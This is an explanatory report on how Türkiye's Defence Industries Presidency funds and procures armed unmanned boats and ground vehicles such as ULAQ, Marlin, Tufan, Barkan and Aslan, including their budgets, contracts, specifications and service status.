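# Türkiye's Defence Industries Presidency (SSB) and Its Armed Unmanned Surface Vessels and Ground Vehicles

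## What is the SSB, and how do unmanned boats and ground vehicles fit its plans?

The Presidency of Defence Industries (Savunma Sanayii Başkanlığı, SSB) is the Turkish state body that buys weapons for the country's armed forces and other security services. It is also responsible for building up the Turkish companies that make those weapons. Among unmanned systems, Türkiye is best known for its armed aerial drones, and since about 2021 SSB has backed similar work on water and on land. Unmanned surface vessels (USVs) and unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) are boats and land vehicles with no crew aboard. Each is steered by a remote operator, its own software, or both. Turkish examples include the armed boats ULAQ and Marlin and the ground vehicle Barkan.

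Law 3238 created the body now called SSB in 1985 to develop a modern arms industry and supply the armed forces quickly, according to SSB's annual performance programme, *2026 Yılı Performans Programı* (2026). A 1989 decree made it an undersecretariat. The government moved it under the president in 2017, and it took its present name in 2018. English names for it still vary. SSB has used "Secretariat of Defence Industries" on its own website, and newspapers often call it an "agency".

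The Defence Industry Executive Committee (SSİK) sits above SSB and is the highest Turkish body deciding on arms purchases. The president chairs it and sets its agenda. The other members are a vice president, the ministers of finance, the interior, defence and industry, the chief of the general staff, and the head of SSB. SSB serves as the committee's secretariat and carries out its decisions, so the head of SSB votes on purchases and is then responsible for delivering them.

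### The users, the buyer and the makers

The armed forces say what they need and later operate the equipment. SSB finds the money, contracts companies to build the equipment and checks the result. In October 2025 it had 1,039 staff, fewer than the number of its projects.

SSB both buys from the defence industry and owns shares in some of its companies. In an audit for 2024, the Turkish Court of Accounts (Sayıştay, 2025) listed SSB's holdings, which include 45% of the aircraft maker Türk Havacılık ve Uzay Sanayii, 34% of the naval and software engineering firm STM, and all of Savunma Sanayi Teknolojileri, whose fields include autonomous systems and robotics. SSB also holds 15% of TRtest, which tests and certifies equipment.

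That list does not include the companies behind the best-known unmanned boats and ground vehicles. The closest entry is a 1% stake in Aselsan's venture in Kazakhstan. The Turkish Armed Forces Foundation is the majority owner of both Aselsan, an electronics company, and Havelsan, a software company. The foundation exists to support the military, so both firms have close ties to their main customer, but neither belongs to SSB. Meteksan, which makes defence electronics, is part of the Bilkent group, the business arm of Bilkent University in Ankara. Ares, Sefine and Yonca are private shipyards.

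### From a military need to a production contract

A purchase starts with a stated need. The armed forces' needs come from a military document called the Strategic Target Plan, while those of the gendarmerie, coast guard and police follow the interior ministry's security priorities. The service that wants the equipment also sets the specifications and standards, which SSB must take into account when it writes the contract.

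The Executive Committee then decides whether Turkish firms should make the item or, if necessary, SSB should buy it abroad. The committee can also instruct SSB to fund research, order a prototype, pay a company in advance or place a long-term order. The governing presidential decree does not set a fixed sequence for these steps. The committee may make one decision before anything is built and another after trials, about whether to buy in quantity.

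After the decision, SSB asks companies for proposals and negotiates with them. A firm may first build a prototype so that users can see what they would be getting. Acceptance tests then check the product against the contract. The decree makes SSB responsible for this check and for quality control. Passing these tests shows that the machine met the agreed specification, but not how it would perform against an enemy who jams its radio link, unless the specification covered jamming. The last step is a production contract, under which SSB pays the company to deliver the machine in quantity.

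In July 2022 the armoured vehicle maker FNSS signed a statement of intent with SSB for heavy-class ground vehicles. Daily Sabah's *Turkey eyes UAV-like breakthrough in unmanned land vehicles* (2022) described the agreement as covering mass production, but in the same article FNSS's general manager, Nail Kurt, said the contract would serve as a proof of concept. He said the parties had defined the duties and subsystems of five vehicles, but FNSS still had to finish its proposals and submit them to SSB. Kurt expected deliveries in 2023, perhaps with one or two simple models ahead of the rest, and changes to the vehicles once soldiers had used them. SSB and the Land Forces Command had asked for weapons and some autonomous features. An earlier FNSS vehicle had no autonomous features.

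That gap between "mass production" and a proof of concept for five vehicles matters when reading any announcement about these systems, because a signing ceremony can take place at almost any stage of the process.

### The administrative budget and the weapons fund

SSB's 2026 budget is 1,546,524,000 lira (about 1.55 billion), none of which is for buying weapons. Three quarters goes on salaries, and most of the rest on social insurance, running costs, computers and building repairs. SSB expected to spend about 1.80 billion lira by the end of the year, according to its mid-year financial report, *2026 Yılı Kurumsal Mali Durum ve Beklentiler Raporu*.

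SSB pays for weapons from the Defence Industry Support Fund (SSDF), a central bank account that it manages outside the general state budget. The fund's money comes mainly from fixed shares of the income, corporation, motor vehicle and inheritance taxes. According to Sayıştay, the fund took in 215.4 billion lira in 2024 and spent 171.3 billion, nearly all of it on goods and services. SSB's administrative budget is separate and much smaller. Spending from it that year was 1.0 billion lira, so the fund spent about 170 times as much.

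Nearly all of SSB's administrative money comes from the fund, and the law caps it at 2% of the fund's income. Projects draw on the fund too, or on money that the ministry or service concerned transfers from its own budget. The government has proposed a total of 3.454 trillion lira for all Turkish defence and security bodies in 2027, according to *Türkiye’nin 2027 Savunma ve Güvenlik Bütçesi 3,45 Trilyon Liraya Ulaştı* (Şencan, 2026). That total is distinct from both the fund and SSB's administrative budget.

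The arrangement limits what outsiders can learn. The budget committee of TBMM, the Turkish parliament, reviews SSB's budget, final accounts and audit report. The fund's budget is not part of the budget law, though parliament receives the fund's audit. The auditors judged the 2024 accounts reliable in all important respects, but their report breaks down spending by type, such as staff or purchases, and gives no figure for any single boat or vehicle.

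### What the 2024–2028 plan contains

SSB's 2026 performance programme sets out the goals of its 2024–2028 strategic plan. The three broad aims are a competitive and sustainable industry, future technologies developed with national means, and greater capacity in SSB and the sector. The plan sets 14 targets under these aims. The targets most relevant to unmanned boats and ground vehicles commit SSB to gaining skills in "breakthrough" technologies and to developing new platforms with as much Turkish content as possible.

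None of the 14 specifically concerns unmanned boats or ground vehicles. The programme sets no purchase quantity, delivery date or level of autonomy for them. It has no line for ULAQ, Marlin or Barkan, or for the purchase of 100 expendable vessels, which carry an explosive charge to their target. SSB measures its yearly performance by only two indicators, both of which describe the whole defence and aviation industry.

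| Indicator (billion US dollars) | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2026 target | 2027 forecast | 2028 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry turnover | 20.2 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Industry exports | 7.15 | 7.26 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 |

SSB dated the programme 22 January 2026. About a week later, SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, told a conference in Antalya that exports had passed $10 billion in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish defense industry eyes major 2026 milestones*. By that count, the industry had already beaten its 2026 export target in 2025. Görgün was adding goods and services together, which may account for some of the difference. The newest official goals, for 2027, are $11.5 billion in exports and 84% domestic content, according to TRT Haber's *Savunmada 2027 hedefi*.

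The programme lists autonomy and artificial intelligence as fields of research. SSB quotes the national development plan's promise to support research and product development in quantum technology, AI, autonomous systems and hypersonics, for military and civilian use, but attaches no figure to it. The president's annual programme for 2026 is slightly more concrete. It provides for nine AI research projects, according to *Türkiye's 2026 defense strategy targets quantum and AI breakthroughs* (Şanlı, 2025), but it also sets no goal for unmanned boats or ground vehicles. The AI that SSB describes in most detail is BİLGİN, an office chatbot that answers staff questions about internal procedures, translates, and summarises documents.

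SSB's published plan, at 32 pages, could not list all its projects. SSB was running about 1,400 in 2025, up from just over 1,000 in 2023, and Yeni Akit's *150 milyar doları aştı! Türkiye savunmada destan yazıyor* (2026) put the industry's total at nearly 1,500 in November 2026. Sayıştay also noted that the defence industry security law of 2004, Law 5202, and its regulations keep projects paid for by the fund out of budgeting by strategic plan and performance. The published plan therefore covers the institution, while weapons are planned separately and largely out of public view. The plan's lack of targets for boats and ground vehicles does not show a lack of interest in them. SSB may well have internal targets, but nobody can use the published plan to hold it to them.

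### The aim of repeating the drones' success

The public ambition comes from speeches and interviews. İsmail Demir, who led SSB before Görgün, said the aim was to repeat at sea and on land what Türkiye had achieved with aerial drones. SSB's sector strategy for 2018–2022, which has a foreword by Demir, already included standard abbreviations for unmanned sea and land vehicles. The abbreviations are weak evidence of a programme, but they show that planners were using the terms before the first armed boats drew attention.

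By mid-2022, comparisons with aerial drones were common in the industry. Daily Sabah reported that Turkish firms were exporting aerial drones to more than 20 countries, and the industry hoped for the same success with ground vehicles. But Kurt said Türkiye and the rest of the world were "still at the very beginning" with ground vehicles and their autonomy.

Under Görgün, the SSB's headline goals still concern aircraft. From the Antalya speech, Hürriyet Daily News singled out the first deliveries of Kızılelma, an unmanned combat aircraft, and a production contract for the Kaan fighter jet. Görgün's foreword to the 2026 performance programme mentions neither unmanned boats nor ground vehicles. GDH Digital's *Türk savunma sanayiinde hedef 10 milyar dolarlık ihracat* quotes a speaker named Yılmaz, most likely Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz, as saying that Türkiye has come a long way with both and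 is quickly becoming more skilled. Yılmaz claimed that Turkish aerial drones hold 65% of the world market, but gave no comparable figure for boats or ground vehicles.

Aerial drones are only a partial guide to unmanned ground vehicles and boats. A drone at altitude meets few obstacles and usually has a clear radio path. Ditches, walls and trees can stop a ground vehicle or block its signal, and a small boat has to cope with waves and other traffic. Success in the air has given Turkish firms experience with cameras, control stations and export customers, but it does not show that they can build a vehicle that drives itself across a field.

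### Terms for weapons and autonomy

Several of the technical terms that makers and officials use for these machines mean less than they seem to. A *remote weapon station* is a gun mount that an operator aims and fires from a distance through cameras. A vehicle can carry one without having any autonomy. An *expendable vessel*, which makers call a "kamikaze" boat, is a USV that explodes when it hits its target, so it can attack only once.

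*Electronic warfare* means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and radio signals. An unmanned boat can carry equipment for this, but an opponent's jamming can also cut the boat off from its operator. A *combat management system* is software that combines sensor data and helps operators direct weapons.

*Autonomous navigation* is the ability to follow a route and avoid obstacles without a person steering. A vehicle with this ability does not necessarily choose or attack targets. *Operator approval* is a person's decision to permit a particular use of a weapon, and a vehicle that drives itself may still need it for every shot. A *swarm* is a group of unmanned vehicles that share data and divide tasks among themselves, so several boats in formation, each steered by its own remote pilot, are not a swarm.

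## Which armed surface vessels has Türkiye built, and which are in service?

The Turkish navy had five types of USV in service as of February 2026, according to the trade site Naval News in *Turkish Navy Commissions Havelsan's Sancar Armed USV*: Marlin, ULAQ, Salvo, Albatros-S and Sancar. The article doesn't give the number of boats, and there may be very few. SSB ordered at least four of the five types as prototypes, each for a different role, under separate contracts with the shipyards, according to *Türkiye's domestic USV development project makes progress* (Yaylali, 2024), a report for the defence publisher Janes.

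Turkish firms showed newer boats in 2026, but none has clearly entered service. Most are expendable vessels, and the Defence Industry Executive Committee has reportedly approved the purchase of 100.

| Vessel | Makers | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marlin | Aselsan, Sefine | In navy service since early 2024 |
| Salvo | Dearsan | In navy service; date of entry unclear |
| Albatros-S | Aselsan | In navy service; date of entry unclear |
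| ULAQ 12 | Ares, Meteksan | In navy service since December 2025 |
| Sancar | Havelsan, Yonca-Onuk | In navy service since February 2026 |
| ULAQ 11 | Ares, Meteksan | In service with Qatar's coast guard |
| Tufan | Aselsan, Ares | Launched; navy purchase reported, but not announced by the makers |
| Yaktu | STM, Yonca-Onuk | Exhibited; navy purchase reported |
| KAUX | Aselsan, ASMAR of Chile | Exhibited; agreement to develop and produce it |

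### ULAQ

ULAQ began as a private project. *Turkey's ULAQ armed USV prototype enters sea trials* (Yaylali, 2021) reports that Meteksan and Ares, a shipyard in Antalya, had funded its development since 2018. They started building the prototype in June 2020 and announced it that October. Ares's chief executive, Utku Alanç, credited "our owner's equity investments", according to *Turkish Primes Announce Launching of First Armed Unmmaned Surface Vehicle* (Mönch, 2020). The firms thanked SSB, the defence ministry and the navy in their launch statement, *Turkey's First Indigenous Armed Unmanned Surface Vehicle "ULAQ AUSV" Launched* (Meteksan Defence), but mentioned no state money. Because the boat already existed when SSB became the customer, Ares and Meteksan had until then carried the risk that nobody would buy it.

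The prototype went into the water in early February 2021, about two months late. It carried four Cirit missiles and two larger L-UMTAS missiles, all made by the Turkish company Roketsan. Both types are laser-guided and have a range of about 8 km.

ULAQ first fired live missiles that May, during the navy's Denizkurdu ("Sea Wolf") exercise. After a day of checks and rehearsal, it hit a stationary target 4 km away with two Cirits, according to Shephard's *Ulaq progress continues with first live firing test*. The target was on land, according to Naval News' *Turkey's ULAQ USCV hits the target during Denizkurdu 2021 exercise* (2021). Officials from SSB and the navy attended, according to Meteksan Defence's *World's first laser guided missile system integrated armed unmanned surface vehicle 'ULAQ'* (2021). The firing showed that a boat this small could hit a target with a guided missile at half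 the Cirit's maximum range. But a fixed target on shore is easy to hit, and two shots are too few to judge reliability.

The partners also tested a version with a 12.7 mm machine gun on a remote weapon station, as Sariibrahimoglu reported in *Turkey test fires 12.7 mm RCWS integrated into armed unmanned surface vessel*.

On 27 December 2022, SSB signed its contract for two versions of ULAQ, one for fighting surface vessels and another for hunting submarines. They were expected to enter service within months, according to Naval News' *Turkish Defence Agency signs contract for ULAQ USV procurement*. In late 2024, Onur Yıldırım, who manages unmanned systems at Ares, told Yaylali that the boat had passed its first round of sea acceptance tests and would go to the navy after a second round that December. The navy received it a year later, on 21 December 2025, almost three years after the contract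 was signed, at a ceremony in Istanbul reported in Naval News' *Turkish Navy receives new submarine, landing ship and USV during major ceremony*.

The ULAQ 12, the boat the navy received, is larger than the prototype and has a Turkish engine. The length below comes from Yıldırım, and the ULAQ 12's speed, range and weapons come from TurDef's *Türkiye's ULAQ USV enters naval service with local engine*.

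| | Prototype (2021) | ULAQ 12 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 m | 12 m |
| Top speed | 35 knots | Over 35 knots |
| Range | 215 nautical miles | Over 400 nautical miles |
| Weapons | Four Cirit and two L-UMTAS missiles | 7.62 mm or 12.7 mm machine gun; missiles optional |

The stated range has nearly doubled, while the speed has barely changed. The two ranges may not be strictly comparable, because TurDef's figure is for cruising speed and the prototype's was given without a speed. Yıldırım said the larger hull made the boat more stable and let it carry more.

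It is less clear what the navy's ULAQ can attack. TurDef wrote that the boat "can be outfitted" with missiles, which leaves open whether it has any. In August 2026, Roketsan's general manager, Murat İkinci, described fitting Cirit, L-UMTAS and other missiles to armed USVs as still in progress, according to Yeni Akit's *ROKETSAN entegre ediyor* (2026).

Accounts of its role differ too. Yıldırım described it as a submarine hunter with a Meteksan shallow-water sonar that can detect submarines, underwater vehicles and divers. Naval News called it the surface-warfare version, while TurDef reported that the contract gave it both roles. Yaylali reported in *Turkey unveils latest ULAQ USV variant* that SSB released a video in December 2022 of a ULAQ whose options included lightweight torpedoes and anti-submarine rockets. TurDef's description of the delivered boat mentions neither weapon, so the navy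 may have a USV that can detect submarines but not attack them.

### The sale to Qatar

Qatar was the first foreign buyer of a Turkish unmanned vessel. It signed the contract at the Milipol Qatar fair, according to a Meteksan statement quoted by Daily Sabah. Naval News' *Qatar Coast Guard takes delivery of first ULAQ Armed USV* dated the signing to October 2024 but named a different exhibition in Doha.

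TurDef dated the delivery to 2024, and Naval News dated it to December 2025. The fuller account in Naval News probably explains both dates. The boat reached Qatar in December 2024, then went through testing and acceptance before the coast guard received it a year later. December 2025 is the better delivery date. Ares had probably built most of the boat before the signing, since it arrived only about two months afterward.

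Qatar's ULAQ 11 is closer to the prototype than to the Turkish navy's boat. It is 11 m long and has a top speed of 35 knots. Its range is 400 km (about 215 nautical miles), and it can run for up to 10 hours at cruising speed. It has a 12.7 mm gun instead of missiles, mounted on an Aselsan remote weapon station that operators control from the shore. Qatar's coast guard plans to use it for patrols, surveillance and interceptions in territorial waters. Naval News called it Qatar's first ULAQ but did not say how many the contract covers.

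### Marlin

Marlin's main purpose is electronic warfare. Aselsan and the Sefine shipyard built it to carry equipment normally found on larger warships. Army Recognition's *Türkiye's Aselsan Marlin USV Brings New EW and ISR Power* covers Aselsan's description of that equipment to journalists in October 2025. One system detects radar signals, identifies them and works out their direction. Another transmits signals that make an opponent's radar show false targets or put a real one at the wrong distance or angle. An unmanned boat can do this away from the crewed ships it protects, so an enemy who traces the jamming finds the unmanned boat instead of those ships.

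Marlin is 15 m long and displaces about 21 tonnes. Aselsan lists a top speed of at least 35 knots, an endurance of up to 72 hours and a payload of four tonnes, twice that of the ULAQ prototype. A machine gun on a remote weapon station is optional.

The makers unveiled Marlin in September 2022 at two NATO exercises, REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger, with its electronic warfare equipment aboard. A Sefine executive, Mustafa Civelek, told Naval News that no other USV had such a package. Army Recognition, drawing on Aselsan's presentation, wrote that Marlin did reconnaissance and surveillance and relayed information in Dynamic Messenger, alongside about 100 unmanned systems and 20 warships. The article called the electronic warfare equipment proven but gave no results for the jammer, such as which radars it had deceived or at what range. Taking part in the exercise shows that the boat could work at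 sea with allied forces, but it is much weaker evidence that the jamming works.

Marlin became the Turkish navy's first USV in early 2024. Tringham (2024), in *Marlin USV deploys with surface warships for first time*, gives the date as 19 January and the boat's designation as TCB 1101. Yaylali says it was commissioned in February. Tringham's date is more specific and probably better, though the two dates may refer to different ceremonies.

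That May the boat joined more than 100 ships and aircraft in another Denizkurdu exercise. According to the defence ministry, it spent three days on electronic warfare and reconnaissance, and operators controlled it by satellite for the first time in that exercise. The ministry also said that USVs with guided missiles would join the fleet later, which suggests that the Marlin then in service had none.

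Missiles have since appeared on Marlin, at least at exhibitions. Roketsan's Çakır is a jet-powered cruise missile that operators can redirect or call off in flight. DefenseMirror's *Turkey Integrates Cakır Cruise Missile into Marlin Armed Unmanned Marine Vehicle* (2025) reported that Roketsan had integrated the missile, and that a Marlin carried it at the IDEF fair in Istanbul. But a year later, İkinci was still fitting Çakır and other missiles to USVs. "Integrated" may mean only that the missile fits on the deck, or that the boat can also aim and launch it. DefenseMirror did not report Marlin firing Çakır, although the boat had earlier test-fired a different missile, Kuzgun.

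In November 2025 SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, announced that a version called Marlin 100 EW had completed its tests. C4Defence described it as a new-generation vessel with electronic warfare equipment and a remote weapon station. The announcement did not include test conditions or results, and it is unclear whether the vessel is a new boat or an upgrade of the one already in service.

### Salvo, Albatros-S and Sancar

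The Dearsan shipyard launched its missile boat Salvo in January 2022. Salvo is nearly 15 m long and has a top speed of 45 to 60 knots, depending on the configuration, which makes it the fastest of the larger boats on paper. In May 2022 it hit a moving target in the Sea of Marmara with a Cirit missile, as Yaylali (2022) reported from the company's announcement. This was a harder test than ULAQ's shot at a stationary target, but like ULAQ's, it was a single firing reported by the maker.

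Aselsan's Albatros-S is designed to operate in groups. SSB released a video of the first trial with eight boats in December 2022. Aselsan also has an expendable version of Albatros. Naval News' *Aselsan Showcases Kiliç Kamikaze Underwater Drones at Efes* (2026) reports that eight Albatros boats and other unmanned systems took part in a 2023 drill in the eastern Mediterranean in which a ship was sunk. The article does not specify how many boats hit the ship or how much of the damage they did.

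Havelsan and the Yonca-Onuk shipyard developed Sancar for surface combat and mine countermeasures. It runs a reduced version of Advent, Havelsan's combat management system for Turkish warships, so Sancar can share data with those ships. Tringham reported in *NAVDEX 2025* that in early 2025 the partners were finishing acceptance trials of a single 12.7 m prototype and expected to hand it to SSB by early May. The navy commissioned Sancar on 24 February 2026. Yonca-Onuk has also started designing a 22 m version with a range of more than 500 nautical miles.

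In December 2025, Naval News named ULAQ as the fifth type in the fleet and listed Sancar among the four already commissioned. Its February 2026 report swapped the two. Both reports list the same five boats and differ only in the order, and Sancar's February ceremony supports the later report.

In 2024 Yaylali reported that the boats from Ares, Yonca-Onuk and Dearsan were on track to join the fleet by the end of that year. At least two missed that date, ULAQ by nearly 12 months and Sancar by nearly 14.

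### Tufan and the underwater vehicles shown with it

Tufan is an expendable vessel that Aselsan developed and Ares builds. The two firms unveiled it at the SAHA fair in Istanbul in May 2026, and it first appeared in public on the water that August, at a technology festival in the Gölcük naval shipyard. Ares said at the time that Tufan had completed its sea trials. It did not say where the trials took place, how long they lasted or which systems they covered, as the former Turkish naval officer Ozberk noted in *TUFAN Kamikaze USV Launched at TEKNOFEST Mavi Vatan 2026*.

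The boat is 8.1 m long, with a petrol engine and a waterjet. Aselsan claims a top speed of 50 knots or more and a range of 200 nautical miles at 35 knots. At that speed the fuel would last about 5 hours 40 minutes. A boat that explodes on its target does not need fuel to return, so it could in principle strike near the limit of its range. Waiting or searching for a target would shorten its reach.

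Aselsan intends Tufan to hit ships and coastal infrastructure. The company has not published the warhead's weight. *Turkey to buy 100 one-way explosive naval drones for swarm attacks* (Yaylali, 2026) compares Tufan's explosive payload to one Mk 82, a standard American 500-pound bomb.

Aselsan showed two expendable underwater vehicles, both named Kılıç ("sword"), beside Tufan in May. *SAHA 2026* (Yaylali, 2026) lists Kılıç 10 as 1.2 m long with a range of 10 nautical miles. Kılıç 200 is 3.5 m long and can travel 100 nautical miles, or 200 with an extra battery.

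The two vehicles suit different attacks. Azman explained in *SAHA EXPO 2026* that special forces could launch several Kılıç 10s from an inflatable boat, and that a folding mast with cameras would help identify the target during the final approach. Kılıç 200 would launch from a truck or a USV and mainly attack ships in port. *ASELSAN at SAHA 2026* (2026), an article Aselsan sponsored on Naval News, also lists undersea infrastructure and offshore energy sites as targets. Azman traced the interest in such weapons to Ukraine's use of them, and noted that they are slower than torpedoes but have more endurance. This makes them much better suited to attacking ships at anchor than ships under way.

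### The reported purchase of 100 expendable vessels

The Executive Committee decided in February 2026 to buy 100 expendable vessels for the navy, according to Yaylali in Defense News. SSB is managing the purchase, and three pairs of companies would build the vessels.

| Lead company | Shipyard | Vessel | Reported share | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aselsan | Ares | Tufan | 40 | 10 |
| STM | Yonca-Onuk | Yaktu | 32 | 8 |
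| Havelsan | Sefine | Not named | 32 | 8 |

The shares add up to 104 boats, four more than the approved 100. Yaylali explained that the navy plans to use the boats in groups of four, and that the approved total would need a small adjustment to fit. But 100 is already a multiple of four and could have been split into shares of 36, 32 and 32. The extra boats must come from how the order was divided among the companies, and the final number may still change.

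Yaktu is smaller than Tufan, at 5.8 m and 1.7 tonnes, and runs on diesel. In its data sheet, *KAMIKAZE UNMANNED SURFACE VEHICLE (KUSV) YAKTU*, STM also claims a top speed above 50 knots and a range of 200 nautical miles, but at only 20 knots. At the speeds quoted for their ranges, Yaktu would need 10 hours to cover that distance and Tufan under six. In STM's launch announcement (2026), general manager Özgür Güleryüz presented the boat as a cost-effective way to overwhelm a ship's defences from several directions at once. The company did not publish a price.

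Three months after Yaylali's report, Ozberk wrote that neither Aselsan nor Ares had announced a purchase, a production quantity or a delivery schedule for Tufan. He described the boat at Gölcük as an industry exhibit. The two reports are compatible, because the committee's approval comes before a contract, and companies may not disclose a contract even after signing it. On 2 September, Yeni Akit's headline *KILIÇ ve TUFAN için seri üretim düğmesine basıldı* (2026) announced the start of series production for both Tufan and Kılıç. Without a contract, a quantity or a statement from the makers, the headline is weak evidence that the navy's order has gone ahead. The safest reading is that the committee has approved the purchase, but nobody has publicly confirmed an order or a delivery.

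### KAUX

Aselsan's newest boat, KAUX, is for a different market. The company and ASMAR, Chile's state-owned shipbuilder, unveiled it at a naval fair in Santiago on 1 December 2026 and signed an agreement to develop and produce it. The electric boat is 6.3 m long, with a top speed of 25 knots and up to 24 hours of endurance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Aselsan expands maritime cooperation with Chile*.

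KAUX's listed roles are coastal patrol, surveillance, port security, and search and rescue. The companies mentioned no weapons, so KAUX does not count as one of Türkiye's armed vessels, although its modular design can take different equipment. The agreement involves technology transfer and production in Chile, whereas Qatar bought a finished boat. Aselsan disclosed neither the agreement's value nor a production timetable, according to Anadolu Agency's *Aselsan dhe kompania kiliane ASMAR nënshkruajnë marrëveshje për zhvillimin e mjeteve detare*.

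## What is Barkan, and how did it reach the Turkish army?

Barkan is a small tracked ground vehicle that Havelsan developed to scout, carry loads and support infantry with gunfire. The company unveiled it in February 2021 and entered it in an SSB competition that year. The armed forces added Barkan to their inventory in 2023, and in May 2025 Havelsan announced that SSB had decided on mass production. The third version, Barkan 3, was still awaiting tests in October 2026. Neither SSB nor Havelsan has published how many Barkans the army has ordered or received.

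### SSB's classes and levels

Havelsan describes Barkan as a "medium-class Level 1 autonomous" vehicle. In SSB's projects, the level seems to depend on a vehicle's size and role rather than on how autonomous it is, unlike the levels carmakers use for self-driving cars.

SSB sorts its ground vehicles into light, medium and heavy classes. The light class consists of robots small enough to throw, and its requirements appeared in Defence Turkey's *UGVs to Actively Assist Security Units in Theater* (2020).

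| Light-class level | Weight | Main tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 kg | Quiet reconnaissance in caves and buildings | Remote |
| 2 | Under 3 kg | Reconnaissance and finding traps, including up stairs | Remote, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous |
| 3 | Under 6 kg | Mapping buildings and large areas | Remote or semi-autonomous |

The robots get heavier with each level, but not always more autonomous. A Level 2 robot can work fully autonomously, while a Level 3 robot is at most semi-autonomous.

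Level 1 and Level 2 of the medium class appear to have no published definition. SSB's project page, *Unmanned Land Vehicle (ULV) Projects*, describes vehicles that work "by remote control or autonomously" and does not mention levels. The trade press uses the labels for size. *ASLAN 150M1/G UGV Joins Steadfast Dart 2026 NATO Exercise* (Azman, 2026) puts one version of Aselsan's Aslan in a "Medium-1" class and another in "Medium-2", because the second runs longer and carries heavier weapons. Azman also wrote that Barkan 3 had reached Medium-2 by growing to 1,000 kg.

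The levels are not successive stages of one project either, because SSB signed a production contract for a medium-class Level 2 vehicle while the Level 1 vehicles were still prototypes. Havelsan's phrase therefore most likely means a Level 1 vehicle that is also autonomous, and the level number does not indicate how much Barkan can do without an operator.

### The 2021 competition

C4ISRNet reported that four vehicles had reached the final phase of SSB's medium-class Level 1 competition by June 2021. They were Barkan, Aselsan's Aslan ("lion"), Best Group's Fedai ("bodyguard") and Elektroland's Hançer ("dagger"). All four carried the same type of Aselsan gun mount, SARP, with a 7.62 mm machine gun, which made the firing tests a better comparison of the vehicles themselves. Aselsan was therefore competing against three firms that used its gun mount.

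İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, listed five test categories: general inspection, mobility, autonomy, firing and performance. By late June the vehicles had undergone the inspection, mobility and firing tests. Demir expected the competition to end in July with the autonomy and performance tests, according to an Anadolu Agency report on the aviation site Haber.aero. SSB kept further details confidential. The autonomy test is the closest thing to an official measure of autonomy for this class, but its pass requirements are not public.

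According to their makers' figures, the vehicles were slow and stayed close to their operators. Fedai weighed 400 kg and had a top speed of 10 km/h, about the pace of a jogger. An operator could control it from up to 1,000 m away with a clear line of sight, but only 300 m without one. Hançer could carry 500 kg, run for six hours on a three-hour charge and work up to 1,500 m from its operator. Barkan weighed about 500 kg. Aselsan gave no specifications for Aslan.

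An industry official who had attended some of the tests said, on condition of anonymity, that SSB might choose more than one winner and sign a purchase with each. On 9 November 2021, SSB signed statements of intent about mass production with all four companies. No ranking or scores are public, so we can't tell whether Barkan beat the other vehicles or only passed. The statements were not orders, and Havelsan did not announce a production decision for Barkan until three and a half years later. Aslan also reached an army brigade, but it is unclear what happened to Fedai and Hançer.

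### The Level 2 contract and Aslan

Demir announced the Level 2 contract with Aselsan in an interview that Haber.aero carried. It covered the development and mass production of an armed vehicle for the Land Forces Command. Soldiers could control the vehicle remotely or let it operate autonomously, and the press nicknamed it the "mini-tank". Katmerciler, a maker of armoured vehicles, was to build the platform, and Aselsan had overall responsibility.

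Demir did not give the number of vehicles. Katmerciler's share was worth $621,000 plus 2.8 million lira, with deliveries due to start in 2021, according to SteelRadar's *İnsansız Hava Aracı Teslimatları 2021'de Başlayacak*. That was roughly $1 million at the exchange rates of the time, which suggests a small batch, even for platforms without weapons.

Aslan's military use is better documented than Barkan's. The army's 66th Mechanised Infantry Brigade was in its third year with the smaller Aslan in early 2026, according to Azman. The brigade's Aslans have 7.62 mm guns and masts with day and thermal cameras. Aslan can also fire small laser-guided missiles or carry a non-lethal, loudspeaker-type acoustic weapon.

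The brigade took Aslan to northern Germany in February 2026 for Steadfast Dart, a large NATO exercise. NATO's Joint Force Command Brunssum confirmed the deployment, according to Army Recognition's *Türkiye Deploys ASLAN Combat UGV in NATO’s STEADFAST DART 26* (2026). This confirms from outside Türkiye that a regular army unit operates the vehicle, although an exercise does not show how well Aslan would perform in combat.

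### Heavy vehicles and Demir's complaint

FNSS's statement of intent for five heavy-class vehicles dates from the same ceremony in November 2021, although press coverage from the summer of 2022 can make it seem more recent. The vehicles are called Gölge Süvari ("shadow rider"), according to Shephard Media's *Turkish UGV evolution fails to ease official impatience*. It is unclear whether the army has received any of them.

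For its heavy unmanned vehicle, Aselsan instead converted an existing tracked armoured vehicle, the ACV-15, adding remote controls, autonomous driving equipment, short-range sensors and a 25 mm cannon. The converted vehicle and Aslan took part in the army's 2025 winter exercise at Kars, in sub-zero temperatures, according to TurDef's *ASELSAN’s UGV Platforms Enter the Kars Winter Exercise*.

In a speech at the 2021 ceremony, Demir said Türkiye had started work on unmanned ground vehicles quite some time before and that he did not think progress was fast enough, Haber.aero reported. He told everyone involved to review their work and get better products into the field sooner, because the vehicles would mature only through use. His criticism is useful evidence because he was in charge of the programme and was speaking at an event meant to celebrate it.

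### From entry into service to Barkan 3

Barkan's entry into the inventory became public in July 2023, in Daily Sabah's *Turkish army adds domestic unmanned ground vehicle Barkan to inventory* (2023). Havelsan's director of product development, Veysel Ataoğlu, said the company had spent one and a half to two years field-testing the first version. It then developed Barkan 2 in response to users' comments. Probably only a few vehicles entered service in 2023, since SSB had not yet decided on mass production.

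Havelsan announced that decision in May 2025. Joint Forces News' *BARKAN UGV Entering Mass-Production* (2025) reproduced the company's press release with the date 23 May, but ASDNews' *BARKAN, the 1st Mass-Produced UGV in Its Class* (2025) had carried the same text on 20 May. SSB and Havelsan had signed a contract called BOİKA-1 on 7 January 2025, according to Yüzde 100 Yerli's *Autonomous Units Continue to Develop* (2026). BOİKA-1 is probably the production contract behind the announcement, though Havelsan did not name it there.

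The release called Barkan the first mass-produced ground vehicle "in its class". Whether that is true depends on how Havelsan defines the class. Aselsan had a mass-production contract for a medium-class vehicle years earlier, but that vehicle was Level 2.

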